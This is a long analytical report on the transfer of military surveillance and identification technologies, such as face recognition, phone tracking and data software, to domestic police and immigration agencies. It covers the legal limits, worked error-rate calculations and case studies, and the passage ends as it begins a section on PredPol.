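# Battlefield AI in domestic policing: what fails in the transfer and which controls have worked

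## How military systems reach police, and what changes in law when they do

Police, border and immigration agencies use many systems that armed forces used first or paid to develop. Armoured trucks are the best known, but drones, phone trackers, face scanners and software that joins separate databases probably affect far more people. A *transfer* is the move of such a system, or of its data, methods or software, from military use to a domestic agency. A *transfer control* is any rule, approval, funding condition, contract term or court order that stops a transfer, sets conditions on it or reverses it.

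The United States modeled its professional police on London's Metropolitan Police, as an alternative to a standing army. But *The Image of Combat, Not Community* (Velez, 2025) dates police borrowing from the army to reformers of the early twentieth century, who wanted military order and accountability in police ranks. Los Angeles formed its SWAT unit, a squad with military-style weapons, in response to the Watts riots of 1965, and at first reserved it for shootouts and hostage-takings. This borrowing grew fastest after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the federal government began to treat local police as part of the national security system and to fund their equipment accordingly.

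### Six routes, and who decides on each

A system can pass from soldiers to police by at least six routes, and the decision does not always sit with the same official. (The Department of Defense has also gone by the name Department of War since 2025; its secretary is the same person under either title.)

| Route | Example | Who decides | Where a control can attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus equipment | Mine-resistant trucks from Iraq and Afghanistan go to town police | The Pentagon's Defense Logistics Agency, for police agencies with state approval | The item, which the Pentagon may still own |
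| Loan | The Pentagon lets Customs and Border Protection use an anti-drone laser near the Texas border | The Secretary of Defense | The terms of the loan |
| Same product, two customers | Palantir sells its Gotham data software to armed forces and to police | The buying agency, often with a federal grant | Purchase approval and grant conditions |
| Company built on defence-funded research | A developer of wide-area cameras for the Iraq war starts a company that films Baltimore for its police | The police chief, sometimes with the city's approval | Purchase approval and court orders |
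| Military unit runs the system | Soldiers watch licence-plate alerts for border officers | The Secretary of Defense, at a civil agency's request | Limits on soldiers enforcing civilian law |
| One general-purpose model or service | Microsoft supplies cloud and AI services to Israel's military and to civil agencies | The buying agency, within the supplier's terms | The contract |

Grants from the Department of Homeland Security have become the main way for police to get military-grade equipment, Velez reports, although the 1033 program, which gives police surplus military equipment, gets most of the press coverage. Police can use these grants to buy equipment that includes small drones and robots. The department's three grant programmes totalled well over $1.1 billion in fiscal year 2021. Most of that was for cities at high risk of terrorism, with more than $400 million for states and more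 than $90 million for border work. These totals cover everything the grants buy, so they are only an upper limit on grant spending for military-style equipment. Police can also spend their share of forfeited assets, apparently with no restriction on military-grade purchases. A separate discount scheme lets agencies in 33 states and territories buy at federal prices.

Under section 272 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense may lend any of the department's equipment, whether or not it is surplus, to federal, state or local police for law enforcement purposes. Neighbouring sections let the Secretary send staff to train police on the equipment, maintain it or operate it. Even without lending equipment, the Secretary may, under section 271, give police any information that the forces collect in the normal course of training or operations, if it may be relevant to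 a violation of federal or state law.

Police rarely get software through the surplus route, which passes on property that federal agencies no longer need. The vendor keeps the code and sells separate licences to the army and the police. Palantir released Gotham in 2008 and promoted it for defence and counter-terrorism. Pilot projects in Iraq and Afghanistan used it to try to predict insurgents' use of roadside bombs. Hundreds of police departments can now use it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Military contractors find big profits in war-to-homeland pipeline*, and in 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave the company a $30 million contract for similar software to track undocumented immigrants.

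Hardware increasingly takes the same route. In 2022 Customs and Border Protection gave General Atomics a contract worth up to $528 million for MQ-9 Reapers, the drone that US forces used for strikes in Afghanistan and Iraq. The agency flew MQ-9s in support of federal officers at the 2025 Los Angeles protests. More than 1,000 US law enforcement and security agencies use drones from the manufacturer Skydio. Responsible Statecraft reports that some of the officers who tested Skydio's drones went on to recommend them to other departments, appear in the company's promotional material and help it seek waivers from the aviation regulator. Such ties are a weakness where the buyer's judgement is the only check on a purchase.

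A mayor who tries to keep military technology out of the city by leaving the surplus program will stop trucks and rifles, but not the Gotham subscription. To stop the subscription, the city has to act on the purchase, the grant that funds it, or the contract.

### Being a target and being a suspect

In war, the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) applies. Its central rule, distinction, allows a force to attack combatants and military objectives but never to attack civilians deliberately. Combatants are lawful targets because of their status, so the attacker does not have to show that a particular soldier has done anything wrong or is about to. The attacker may target a soldier who is asleep or retreating, but not one who has surrendered. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The attacker must still take precautions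 and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Unlike soldiers in war, police officers have no enemy they may target. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and seizures. In ordinary cases, an officer needs reasonable suspicion about an individual for a brief stop, probable cause for an arrest, and a warrant or a recognised exception for a search. Each use of force needs its own justification. European human rights law sets similar limits by requiring any interference with someone's private life to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Borders are an important partial exception, because US officers may carry out routine searches of people entering the country without individual suspicion.

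On a battlefield, a program that estimates whether a man belongs to an armed group bears directly on whether soldiers may lawfully attack him, since membership of the enemy's forces can by itself make him a target. When police use the same program to identify probable gang members, its output settles very little, even if it is just as accurate. Belonging to a gang is not generally a crime, and the officer still needs a reason to think that this man did something.

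*On the Applicable Legal Frameworks and Regulatory Gaps*, by the campaign group Privacy International, points out that treaties on armed conflict never mention privacy or data protection. Lawyers still disagree on whether data counts as property or as an "object" under those treaties. Some would fill the gap by reading the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians as covering intelligence gathering, but that interpretation is not yet a settled rule. Israeli soldiers carried face recognition cameras from the Israeli company Corsight into Gaza and set up checkpoints that scanned people fleeing the fighting. Corsight also sells to airports and for public safety, and Privacy International argues that use in real conflict is part of what makes such systems attractive to later buyers. That use did not test whether collecting the data would be legal in the buyer's own country.

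The law of war is in some respects stricter than the law governing police. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but permits it for domestic riot control. Velez argues that American soldiers also work under denser rules than American police: treaties, Pentagon manuals, and standing rules of engagement, which are military orders stating when and against whom force may be used. Velez calls police guidance on the same equipment "haphazard", but concedes that dense rules did not prevent unlawful killings by US troops in Iraq. The comparison still shows that a police department can acquire the equipment without the training and command approval that came with it in the army, a risk that talk of "militarised police" tends to miss.

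### What the Posse Comitatus Act covers

In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 seems to address this subject directly. Under the act, willfully using the armed forces to execute the laws is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. (A *posse comitatus* was the group of men a sheriff could summon to help enforce the law.) Congress passed the act after southern states objected to the Army's role in law enforcement during Reconstruction. The original text covered the Army. According to the Congressional Research Service, the current text also names the Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, and courts have generally read it to bar soldiers from conducting searches, seizures and arrests.

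The Act limits what soldiers do, but not how police use military equipment. It therefore does not apply when a civilian agency owns and flies a Reaper or when a detective uses Gotham. Anyone reviewing a transfer can set the Act aside once it is clear that no military personnel will take part.

Courts have used several tests to decide whether military involvement in policing violates the Posse Comitatus Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* lists these tests: whether civilian officers made direct active use of military investigators, whether the military's role pervaded the civilian operation, and whether citizens were subjected to regulatory, prescriptive or compulsory military power. Indirect help is allowed under these tests. Brookings' *Domestic military deployments* gives transport, reconnaissance and intelligence gathering as examples,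 which cover much of what sensors and software are used for.

Military support at the Mexican border shows how far indirect help can go. In February 2020 the Department of Homeland Security asked the Pentagon to take on 26 duties there. The Pentagon approved 22 and held back four until it had legal advice. Two of the four would have soldiers monitor systems that automatically collect data such as licence plates at ports of entry and checkpoints, and that display an alert when something is amiss. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the whole executive branch, cleared all four in *Military Support for Customs and Border Protection Along the Southern Border* (2021). It reasoned that monitoring the alerts counts as operating equipment, which Congress had expressly authorised. On this reading, a soldier may run the detection system as long as somebody else stops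 the car, so the Posse Comitatus Act covers less of the process as machines do more of the work before the stop.

Courts do sometimes set the limit earlier. In *United States v. Dreyer* (2015), a Navy investigator used software to search for child pornography on computers throughout Washington state, without limiting the search to military users. The federal appeals court for the western states found that the investigation pervaded civilian law enforcement and broke Pentagon regulations, but it still allowed the evidence.

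The executive branch has meanwhile broadened its view of when troops may make arrests. Since 2025 the government has put six strips of border land in California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas under military control as "National Defense Areas", where unauthorised entry is a crime. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Posse Comitatus Act Prohibits Military Personnel from Making Arrests* (2026) concluded in August that troops may follow trespassers out of such an area and arrest them in its immediate vicinity. The Office reasoned that guarding a base is a military purpose, and that this purpose extends beyond the base's boundary. It took no position on arrests made long after the trespass or far from it. Mirasola (2026), a law professor who used to advise the Pentagon on domestic deployments, replied in *OLC’s Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act* that neither the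 statute nor the case law supports the Office's conclusion. The disagreement matters because arrest is the one thing nearly everybody had agreed the Act forbids.

Prosecutions would normally settle unclear points in a criminal statute like the Posse Comitatus Act, but the Office of Legal Counsel knows of only two, both from 1879, and thinks both defendants were probably acquitted. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2018 that compliance with the Act is ordinarily the result of military self-restraint.

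The National Guard, the part-time force that each state shares with the federal government, mostly falls outside the Act. Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* notes that Guard members usually report to a governor, and they may then enforce the law if their state allows it. The Act binds them only while they are in federal service. In December 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court rejected the legal theory behind the call-up of Guard troops in several cities. On 23 October 2026 a federal appeals court held that the Los Angeles call-up of June 2025 was probably illegal too. In *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, Somin (2026) welcomes that ruling for insisting that judges may review such orders. Both decisions rest on the statute for calling up the Guard, and neither covers what troops may do with a drone feed once they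 are lawfully deployed. Deployments in Memphis and New Orleans continued under state control with the governors' consent. The specialists at the June 2026 session on which Brookings' *Domestic Deployments After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) is based described the Act's exceptions as something of a wild west, with very little oversight of the deployments themselves.

### Design assumptions and the portability trap

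A legal transfer can still go badly because the system was designed for different conditions. *Design assumptions are* what a system's builders took for granted about the people, the place, the operators and the consequences of error. The builders of mine-resistant trucks assumed roadside bombs and ambushes, and accepted a great deal of weight in return for protection. Velez notes that in American towns the same trucks tear up roads, tip over and cost a lot to maintain.

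A truck that doesn't suit its surroundings is easy to spot, but the same mismatch in software usually isn't visible. For this reason, engineers of self-driving vehicles write down the conditions under which tests have shown a system to work safely, such as dry motorways in daylight below a certain speed. They call these conditions the *operational design domain*. Outside them, nobody has evidence of whether the system works. A police buyer can ask for the same kind of statement about a face scanner, covering the lighting and camera distance in the tests, the size of the photo database, the mix of people in front of the camera, and who checked each match before anyone acted on it.

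*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gave the name *portability trap* to the failure to see that an algorithm built for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. The paper traces the trap to programmers learning to admire code that is abstract enough to reuse anywhere. One method of sorting cases into two classes can predict who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee, so these look like a single problem to the programmer. But if the method wrongly clears a weak applicant in a first screening of CVs, the employer loses an hour on an interview, whereas if it wrongly labels a defendant dangerous, that person may stay in jail. An error rate that is fine for the employer can therefore be intolerable for the court, and nothing in the code records this difference.

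Retraining the system on local data corrects for only some of what changes in the transfer. A learning system learns the joint distribution p(x, y), which is how often each input pattern x occurs with each true answer y. That distribution shifts in a new place, and techniques such as domain adaptation correct for the shift. Selbst and colleagues object that these techniques treat the entire change of setting as a change in p(x, y). Much of what changes between a combat zone and a county is in neither variable, including whether the operator trusts the alert, what the operator may lawfully do next, and whether the person affected can contest the result. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes the same error as drawing a "bounding box" around a system and then assuming the box fits a new context.

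Selbst and colleagues wrote about courts, lenders and employers, so extending their argument to armies is an inference. It seems a safe one, because they warn that a tool may transfer badly even between two court districts in the same country.

### The argument that foreign methods return home

Some writers think transfers have a deeper problem than poor fit. Aimé Césaire, the poet and politician from Martinique, argued in *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950) that fascism brought to Europe the violent methods Europeans had tolerated against colonised peoples. The economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall proposed a mechanism for how such methods return in *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018). A government that intervenes abroad faces weaker legal and political limits there, so it can experiment with ways of controlling a population. The people who run the experiments gain skills and a certain view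 of the job. Many later work for domestic agencies or their contractors and bring the tools with them, by then cheaper and proven. The sociologist Julian Go, on whom Velez draws, found an early American case in the police reforms of the 1900s, which borrowed from the army's colonial campaigns. He argues that reformers borrowed most readily where they likened people of colour at home to the enemy abroad.

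Some recent history fits this argument well. Stingrays, which track phones by imitating a mobile phone mast, began as military equipment and were used in Iraq and Afghanistan before they went to police departments. There, they can pick up data from every phone in the area along with the suspect's. But it is hard to show how much of this would have happened without a war. A police force with money and an interest in finding phones might have bought a phone tracker anyway.

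Technology also moves from civilian to military use, and more of it does than before. In *Blurred lines*, Ams (2021) criticises the merging of military and police technology but notes that research spending has shifted towards civilian uses, above all in information technology. Clearview AI built its face recognition system by collecting people's pictures from the open internet, a practice that data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France, Germany and Austria, among others, found unlawful. The company then offered the system free to Ukraine's defence ministry. Skydio, whose drones have flown in Gaza and Ukraine, started out selling to hobbyists. Even Palantir has partly civilian origins, since its founders took their starting idea from fraud detection at the payments company PayPal.

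Military origin is therefore weak evidence that a system is defective. Two-way radio and satellite navigation also came from military programmes, and few people would want police to stop using them. A civilian origin doesn't show that a product is sound either, as Clearview illustrates. A system's origin is a reason to ask what its builders assumed, and answering that requires examining the system and the place where police will use it.

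Some new systems are developed for military and civil use at the same time, rather than being transferred from one to the other. A Dutch research programme called STEADFAST is developing drone swarms for both soldiers and first responders, and air forces and civil emergency services are both involved in the design. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study from inside the project, Longo (2026) warns that data, algorithms and categories migrate between civil and military uses, and wants the architecture to limit the purposes they can be used for from the start. A fire brigade that buys such a swarm may sort casualties by categories that an air force helped to choose.

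## Checking error rates: identifying and tracking people

Most of a scanner's alerts may be wrong when an agency moves it to a place with fewer suspects in the crowd and uses a longer watchlist, even if the software is unchanged. A reviewer can estimate the size of this effect with two short calculations, using figures that any serious supplier should have.

### Fewer targets among the people checked

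Suppliers usually describe a detection system by its *sensitivity*, the share of real targets who set off an alert, and its *specificity*, the share of other people who don't. But an officer looking at an alert needs to know how likely it is that this person is a target. That also depends on the *base rate*, the share of the people checked who are targets.

Call the sensitivity *s*, the specificity *c* and the base rate *b*. The share of alerts that are right is then:

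*s* × *b* ÷ (*s* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of people checked who are targets and set off an alert. The denominator adds the share who set off an alert but are not targets. The table applies the formula to a million people and a system with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Base rate | Targets | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
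|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | about 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |

When soldiers stop men near the site of an ambush, the base rate might be close to 1 in 10, and the soldiers would learn to trust the alerts. At a railway station where a camera looks for a few wanted people, it might be 1 in 10,000 or less. An officer who trusted the station's alerts as much as the soldiers trusted theirs would be wrong roughly 99 times in 100.

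The system could still be useful there, because it has narrowed a million people down to about ten thousand and missed only one of the hundred targets. If the officer's next step is to compare two photographs, a false alert wastes a minute, but using the system is indefensible if the next step is an arrest.

The calculation optimistically assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 99% in the new place, but new cameras and new faces usually change them too. It also assumes that the system checks each person once. A commuter who passes the camera 500 times a year would set off about five false alerts at 99% specificity, and perhaps far more if she looks like someone on the list.

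### More records to compare each person with

Face, fingerprint and iris systems turn an image into a string of numbers and score how similar two such strings are. If the score is above a threshold that the system's owner sets, the system reports a match. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but identifying a stranger takes a search, which compares one image with every record in a *gallery*. Every comparison is another chance of a *false match*, which wrongly links a person to someone else's record.

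In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) sets out how to calculate the risk of a false match when a system searches for someone who is not in the gallery. Grother works on face recognition tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. If FMR is the false match rate of a single comparison and *N* is the number of people in the gallery, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*. The expected number of false matches is *N* × FMR. When *N* × FMR is far below 1, the two values are nearly the same.

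If a system makes one false match per million comparisons, searching a watchlist of 10,000 people will produce about one false match in every hundred searches. With a gallery of 200 million images, each search will produce about 200 false matches.

The number of false matches also depends on the number of searches. In Grother's example, a casino keeps a list of 500 known cheats and uses the same one-in-a-million setting. Each visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match. With 10,000 visitors a day, even this small list produces five false alarms daily.

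These figures assume that every pair of people is equally likely to produce a false match, that the comparisons are independent, and that the owner leaves the threshold alone as the gallery grows. In practice owners raise it. The owner of the 200-million-image gallery would need a false match rate of one in 20 billion to get back to 0.01 false matches per search. The figure of 200 therefore shows why the threshold has to rise with the size of the gallery, and isn't a forecast of what an officer will see on the screen. Grother adds that some algorithms don't follow the formula, and that their false matches per search stay roughly constant as the gallery grows. A supplier with such an algorithm can show this by testing it on a gallery of the size the police will use.

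### What the best systems now achieve, and where they fail

For searches, NIST (2021) uses two measures. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that miss them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return somebody anyway. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (July 2024) reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor that came first in most scenarios of NIST's latest round, reported errors on visa and border photos more than 40% lower than those of its 2025 entry. That round included a gallery of 12 million people.

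Grother ran a similar test on his own face. He put a 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms, using photos of himself that included one in shadow and one in full profile. The algorithms ranked him first, with a high score. The objection that police face recognition doesn't work is a few years out of date.

The strong results depend on the threshold, and raising it makes the system miss more people. Grother illustrates the choice with a Clearview AI search whose two best candidates score 43.1 and 42.8. At a threshold of 45 the search returns nothing, and at 42 it returns both as leads. If one of them is the wanted person, the higher threshold misses him, but if neither is, the lower one gives the police two false matches. A clear, recent photograph of the right person usually scores well above the threshold, so raising it causes few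 misses. A hurried photograph taken in the street often scores lower, so a high threshold misses more people in those searches.

Old photographs also increase misses. Grother reports that an algorithm Clearview AI submitted in 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the photographs on file had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

Bad images cause false matches as well as misses. Face recognition has its own operational design domain, which Grother calls a "capture envelope" of pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution. Outside it, a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a stranger. Misses and false matches both increase as a head turns away from the camera.

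The false match rate also differs between groups of people. For one 2023 algorithm at a single threshold, Grother reports about 1 false match in 16,000 comparisons between Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 between Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65. Searches have the same problem. When NIST set thresholds so that about 1 in 500 searches using a photo of an Eastern European woman would give a false positive, one algorithm wrongly matched East Asian women to other East Asian women in 1 search in 16. Most algorithms have such differences, but their size varies widely, and some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, so NIST advises buyers to "know your algorithm".

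The make-up of the gallery can widen or narrow the gap. Grother gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the first group, 1 in 10 million within the second, and zero between them. If police search for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the gallery, they get 200 false matches in the first group and 8 in the second. The average, about 10% of searches, is far from the rate for either group, so a reviewer who sees only an average should send the paperwork back.

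Suppliers often say that a human checks every match. How much this helps depends on how the agency has configured the system. A detective's search may have no similarity threshold and always return, say, the eight most similar faces. If the wanted person isn't in the gallery, all eight are wrong, and the detective is the only safeguard against arresting one of them. Comparing unfamiliar faces is hard, and Grother notes that people do it worse when they are tired, untrained, short of time or looking at members of a group they seldom see. The wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey both followed this kind of search.

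### HIIDE, the scanner from Iraq

The US military's handheld scanner shows how much easier these conditions can be in a war. The Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment (HIIDE), introduced in 2005, was about the size of a large camera. *Huachuca Biometrics Device Separates Friends from Foes* (2008) reported about 7,000 in use in Iraq, at roughly $10,000 each. A soldier scanned a person's irises, fingerprints and face, and the device showed a green light if the person could go or a red one if soldiers should investigate further.

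*Terrorism and New Biometrics Technologies* (Gray, 2008) reports that it compared each person with a watchlist of up to 10,000. The list came from a laptop system called the Biometric Automated Toolset, which stored its records on a central server. At the one-in-a-million rate used above, a full watchlist would produce one false match per hundred searches. Requiring both irises to match would probably produce far fewer.

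The makers advertised recognition by iris, fingerprint and face. However, *Enhancing the Usability of the Human Machine Interface* (Faddis and Howard, 2010) lists matching only for irises and fingerprints, and lists faces among the data the device collected. For a police buyer who mainly wants face recognition, success with irises and fingerprints in Iraq would not be evidence that it works.

Soldiers used HIIDE under narrow conditions, at arm's length from a person they could make look into the lens and put a finger on the sensor. Government Technology's *Retinal Scanner helps U.S. Army Verify Identities* describes soldiers using it to decide whether a stranger was friend or foe, and on men applying to join the Sons of Iraq, a coalition of local residents that worked with US forces. Many of those scanned may have had some link to the fighting, so the base rate was probably far higher than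 on an American street. Even then, errors depended on how well the soldier handled the device, since a poor scan makes a match less reliable. A police buyer would need to know how often a red light was wrong in the field and how often someone on the list got a green light. The number of devices in service doesn't show either.

The device's sellers sought buyers outside the army almost from the start. Tech Monitor reported that by 2006 Viisage, which then sold the device, was offering it for border checkpoints, airports, detention centres and the civil market. An investor quoted in Security World Market's *SecuriMetrics receives biometrics order value 10 million USD* hoped it would help secure "our troops, our borders and our civilians". By July 2010 the next model had a new owner, L-1 Identity Solutions, which named law enforcement among the device's intended users, according to SecureIDNews'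 *L-1 introduces new biometric device* (2010).

That model, the HIIDE 5, could hold up to 500,000 people's records, 50 times as many as the old watchlist, according to the product listing *L-1 Identity Solutions HIIDE 5 Visitor Management*. Searching that many records at an unchanged threshold would raise the expected number of false matches from 0.01 to 0.5 per search. A police department that bought the new model because of the old one's record in Iraq would have been relying on results from a much easier task.

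### Mobile Fortify, the app from the border

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use to photograph someone's face and search government databases for it. It came from border checks rather than the battlefield, but it is relevant here because it has gone through the same change of conditions as a military scanner would, on a very large scale. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (July 2025) described it as border technology that ICE had put to a new use on American streets.

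US Customs and Border Protection matches travellers' faces through its Traveler Verification Service, and NIST (2021) tested face search with this use in mind. When a passenger boards an international flight, the system can compare her face with photographs of the few hundred people due on board. She stands still and looks at a fixed camera. Almost everyone in the queue is in that set of photographs, so almost every match is correct. If the system fails to match her, she shows her passport.

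Each of these conditions changes on the street. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on Department of Homeland Security databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. Many of those are presumably repeat pictures of the same travellers, and a search may not cover them all, but one that did would produce 1,200 false matches at the one-in-a-million setting. No agent could work with that many, so the department must be using a far stricter threshold. A reviewer should ask what it is and how many people the app misses as a result. A miss at the airport delays the traveller by a minute, but an agent on the street could take it as a sign that the person has no lawful record.

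There is still a good technical case for the app. If one in ten of the people agents scan is in the gallery, about 99% of matches would be right, based on NEC's 2024 test figures. NEC also built Mobile Fortify, according to the campaign site Ban the Cams' *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026), but the app may not run the algorithm that NIST tested. On these figures, the department's description of the app as a tool for identifying people looks fair.

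The figures come from a test, though, and the share of correct matches falls quickly outside the test conditions. If the false positive rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 16, as it did for East Asian women with one algorithm, only about 64% of matches would be right. The number of false matches also grows with the number of searches. The vendor Facia (2026) cites Illinois court documents that put the number of uses above 100,000. Even at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, 100,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery would produce about 100 false matches.

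Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrants' rights group, cites a press report that the app misidentified a woman twice. One case isn't enough to calculate an error rate, but it suggests that a second scan is a weak check on the first, since both search the same records for the same face. beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, quoting the magazine WIRED, says the app can't verify identities. Verification compares a face with the record of the person someone claims to be, whereas a search of a large gallery produces a lead that somebody then has to confirm.

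The errors probably don't fall evenly across racial groups. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, write that agents relied on the app in Operation Metro Surge, a federal campaign in Minnesota earlier in 2026. The City of Minneapolis estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests. The higher false match rates that NIST found for many African faces are one reason to expect more errors among Black residents, on top of any bias in whom agents choose to scan. Testing the app's own algorithm at its working threshold, on faces like those in Minneapolis, would show how large the difference is.

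The department's privacy review would have been a natural place to ask for such a test. US law requires a *privacy impact assessment*, a published review, for many federal systems that collect personal data. The department first uses a shorter form, the privacy threshold analysis, to decide whether a system needs the full review. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), the form for Mobile Fortify shows that people can't opt out and that ICE keeps the data, including data on US citizens, for 15 years. Ban the Cams reports that the department weakened its privacy reviews and removed department-wide limits on face recognition, and that these changes allowed it to approve the app quickly. The department linked the rollout to an executive order on immigration enforcement that the president signed on his first day in office.

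In November 2025 a coalition led by EPIC asked the department's chief privacy officer to end ICE's use of face recognition in the field. Its letter quoted the department's own description of the technology as "inherently privacy sensitive". In June 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. CBP had already released a version for state and local police in November 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*). That version reportedly gave officers no details about the person and showed only an instruction to let the person go or contact ICE, similar to HIIDE's green and red lights. By February 2026 it was no longer in Google's app store.

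Some of the lawsuits concern what happens to people after agents record them, which error rates don't measure. In July 2026 three people who had observed immigration enforcement sued the department, alleging that it had illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of its trusted traveller programmes (Raw Story, *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces*, 2026). Observers also brought a case in Maine, and records from it were still coming out in October. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) uses those records to trace how ICE's data on a person can reach CBP's border screening. If the app attaches the wrong name to a face, the mistake could reach border screening in the same way and affect the person with that name when they next cross the border.

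### Israel's phone tracking

Nobody has published a side-by-side comparison of HIIDE or Mobile Fortify with ordinary police work, but Israel has one for a security system it used on its general population. *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* (Cahane, 2021) recounts that Israel's confirmed coronavirus cases rose from about half a dozen to 178 within a fortnight in March 2020. The government told the Shin Bet, its domestic security agency, to trace infected people through their mobile phones. Because the Shin Bet is not part of the army, the system was transferred to public health from counter-terrorism rather than from a battlefield.

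The agency worked out where each patient had been in the 10 to 14 days before diagnosis and looked for people who had spent at least 15 minutes within two metres of the patient. The Health Ministry then texted those people, who had to quarantine. Phone location data is probably too coarse to show reliably that two people were within two metres of each other, especially if they were in different flats or on different floors. An analyst following a terrorism suspect can check a doubtful contact against other intelligence, but nobody could do that for half a million people.

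*Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, a 2020 audit by the State Comptroller of Israel, reports that by 3 August the Shin Bet had examined 43,250 patients and located 499,577 contacts by tracking phones. Of those contacts, 17,719 (about 3.5%) tested positive, compared with about 24% of the contacts whom Health Ministry staff found by questioning patients. For each contact who tested positive, phone tracking therefore sent roughly 27 others into quarantine, and questioning sent about three.

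The Shin Bet replied that its figure had since risen to 4.6%. The Health Ministry put it at 7.3% for the second round of tracking, after adjusting for family members and for contacts counted twice. The adjustment is reasonable, because patients readily name the people they live with, who are also the most likely to catch the disease. A negative test doesn't necessarily mean a contact was wrongly identified, since most people who meet a patient don't get infected. Even allowing for both points, 7.3% is far below 24%.

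The tracking did help. It picked out almost 30% of all confirmed patients, and the Shin Bet estimated that it found 40% to 60% of those who were not relatives of another patient. A bus passenger can't name the person in the next seat, so a phone record may be the only trace of that contact. Israel Hayom (2020) stressed that phone tracking had found three times as many people as questioning had, 394,701 against 132,762. If the audit's percentages apply to those totals, though, questioning led to about 32,000 infected people and phone tracking to about 14,000.

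The auditors also found that the agency kept the data on separate servers, limited access to a few dozen employees and deleted records after 7 days, later 14. It still broke its own rules four times in ways that could affect privacy. The Comptroller recommended more questioning of patients, regular checks of the share of contacts who tested positive, and a text message that described the location findings more precisely.

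In April 2020 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not go on using the Shin Bet in this way without a law, and the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed one on 1 July. In March 2021 the Court restricted the tracking to patients who did not cooperate with human questioning or reported no contacts. Tracking, the less accurate method, thus became a fallback for when questioning failed. When the government later planned to resume tracking, the State Comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, objected. Ynet reported that he cited the 3.5% figure again and said that many people had gone into isolation unnecessarily.

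## Checking software that ranks people and places

A forecast is harder to prove wrong than a face match, which an officer can check by taking fingerprints. If software sends a patrol to a street where it predicts a burglary and none happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or the patrol may have scared the burglar off. If a score gives a 60% chance that a man lives at an address, finding a stranger there doesn't prove the score wrong, because the man should live elsewhere in four out of ten such cases.

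As with a face match, what people do with a score matters most. An army analyst with a ranked list of roads where insurgents may have buried bombs would normally look for more intelligence, such as drone footage or an informant's report, and a wrong lead wastes a few hours. Armies sometimes skip that step. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers spent about 20 seconds on each man whom a system called Lavender had marked as a probable militant before they approved a strike. Still, the military designed its system to include analysts and other sources of intelligence. A police department that buys the software rarely gets either, and often sends officers to a door solely because of a high score.

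### How much of PredPol came from the Army

PredPol, released in 2011, forecasts where in a city crime will happen next. Critics often describe it as counter-insurgency software used on American neighbourhoods, and Truthout's *From Fallujah to the San Fernando Valley, Police Use Analytics* sets out the evidence. In May 2006 two professors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Andrea Bertozzi and Jeffrey Brantingham, received a grant from the US Army Research Office. The Army's title for the project mentioned counterterrorism. With George Mohler, then a junior researcher in the group, they modelled insurgent activity and civilian deaths in Iraq. Brantingham and Mohler later helped found the company that sold PredPol.

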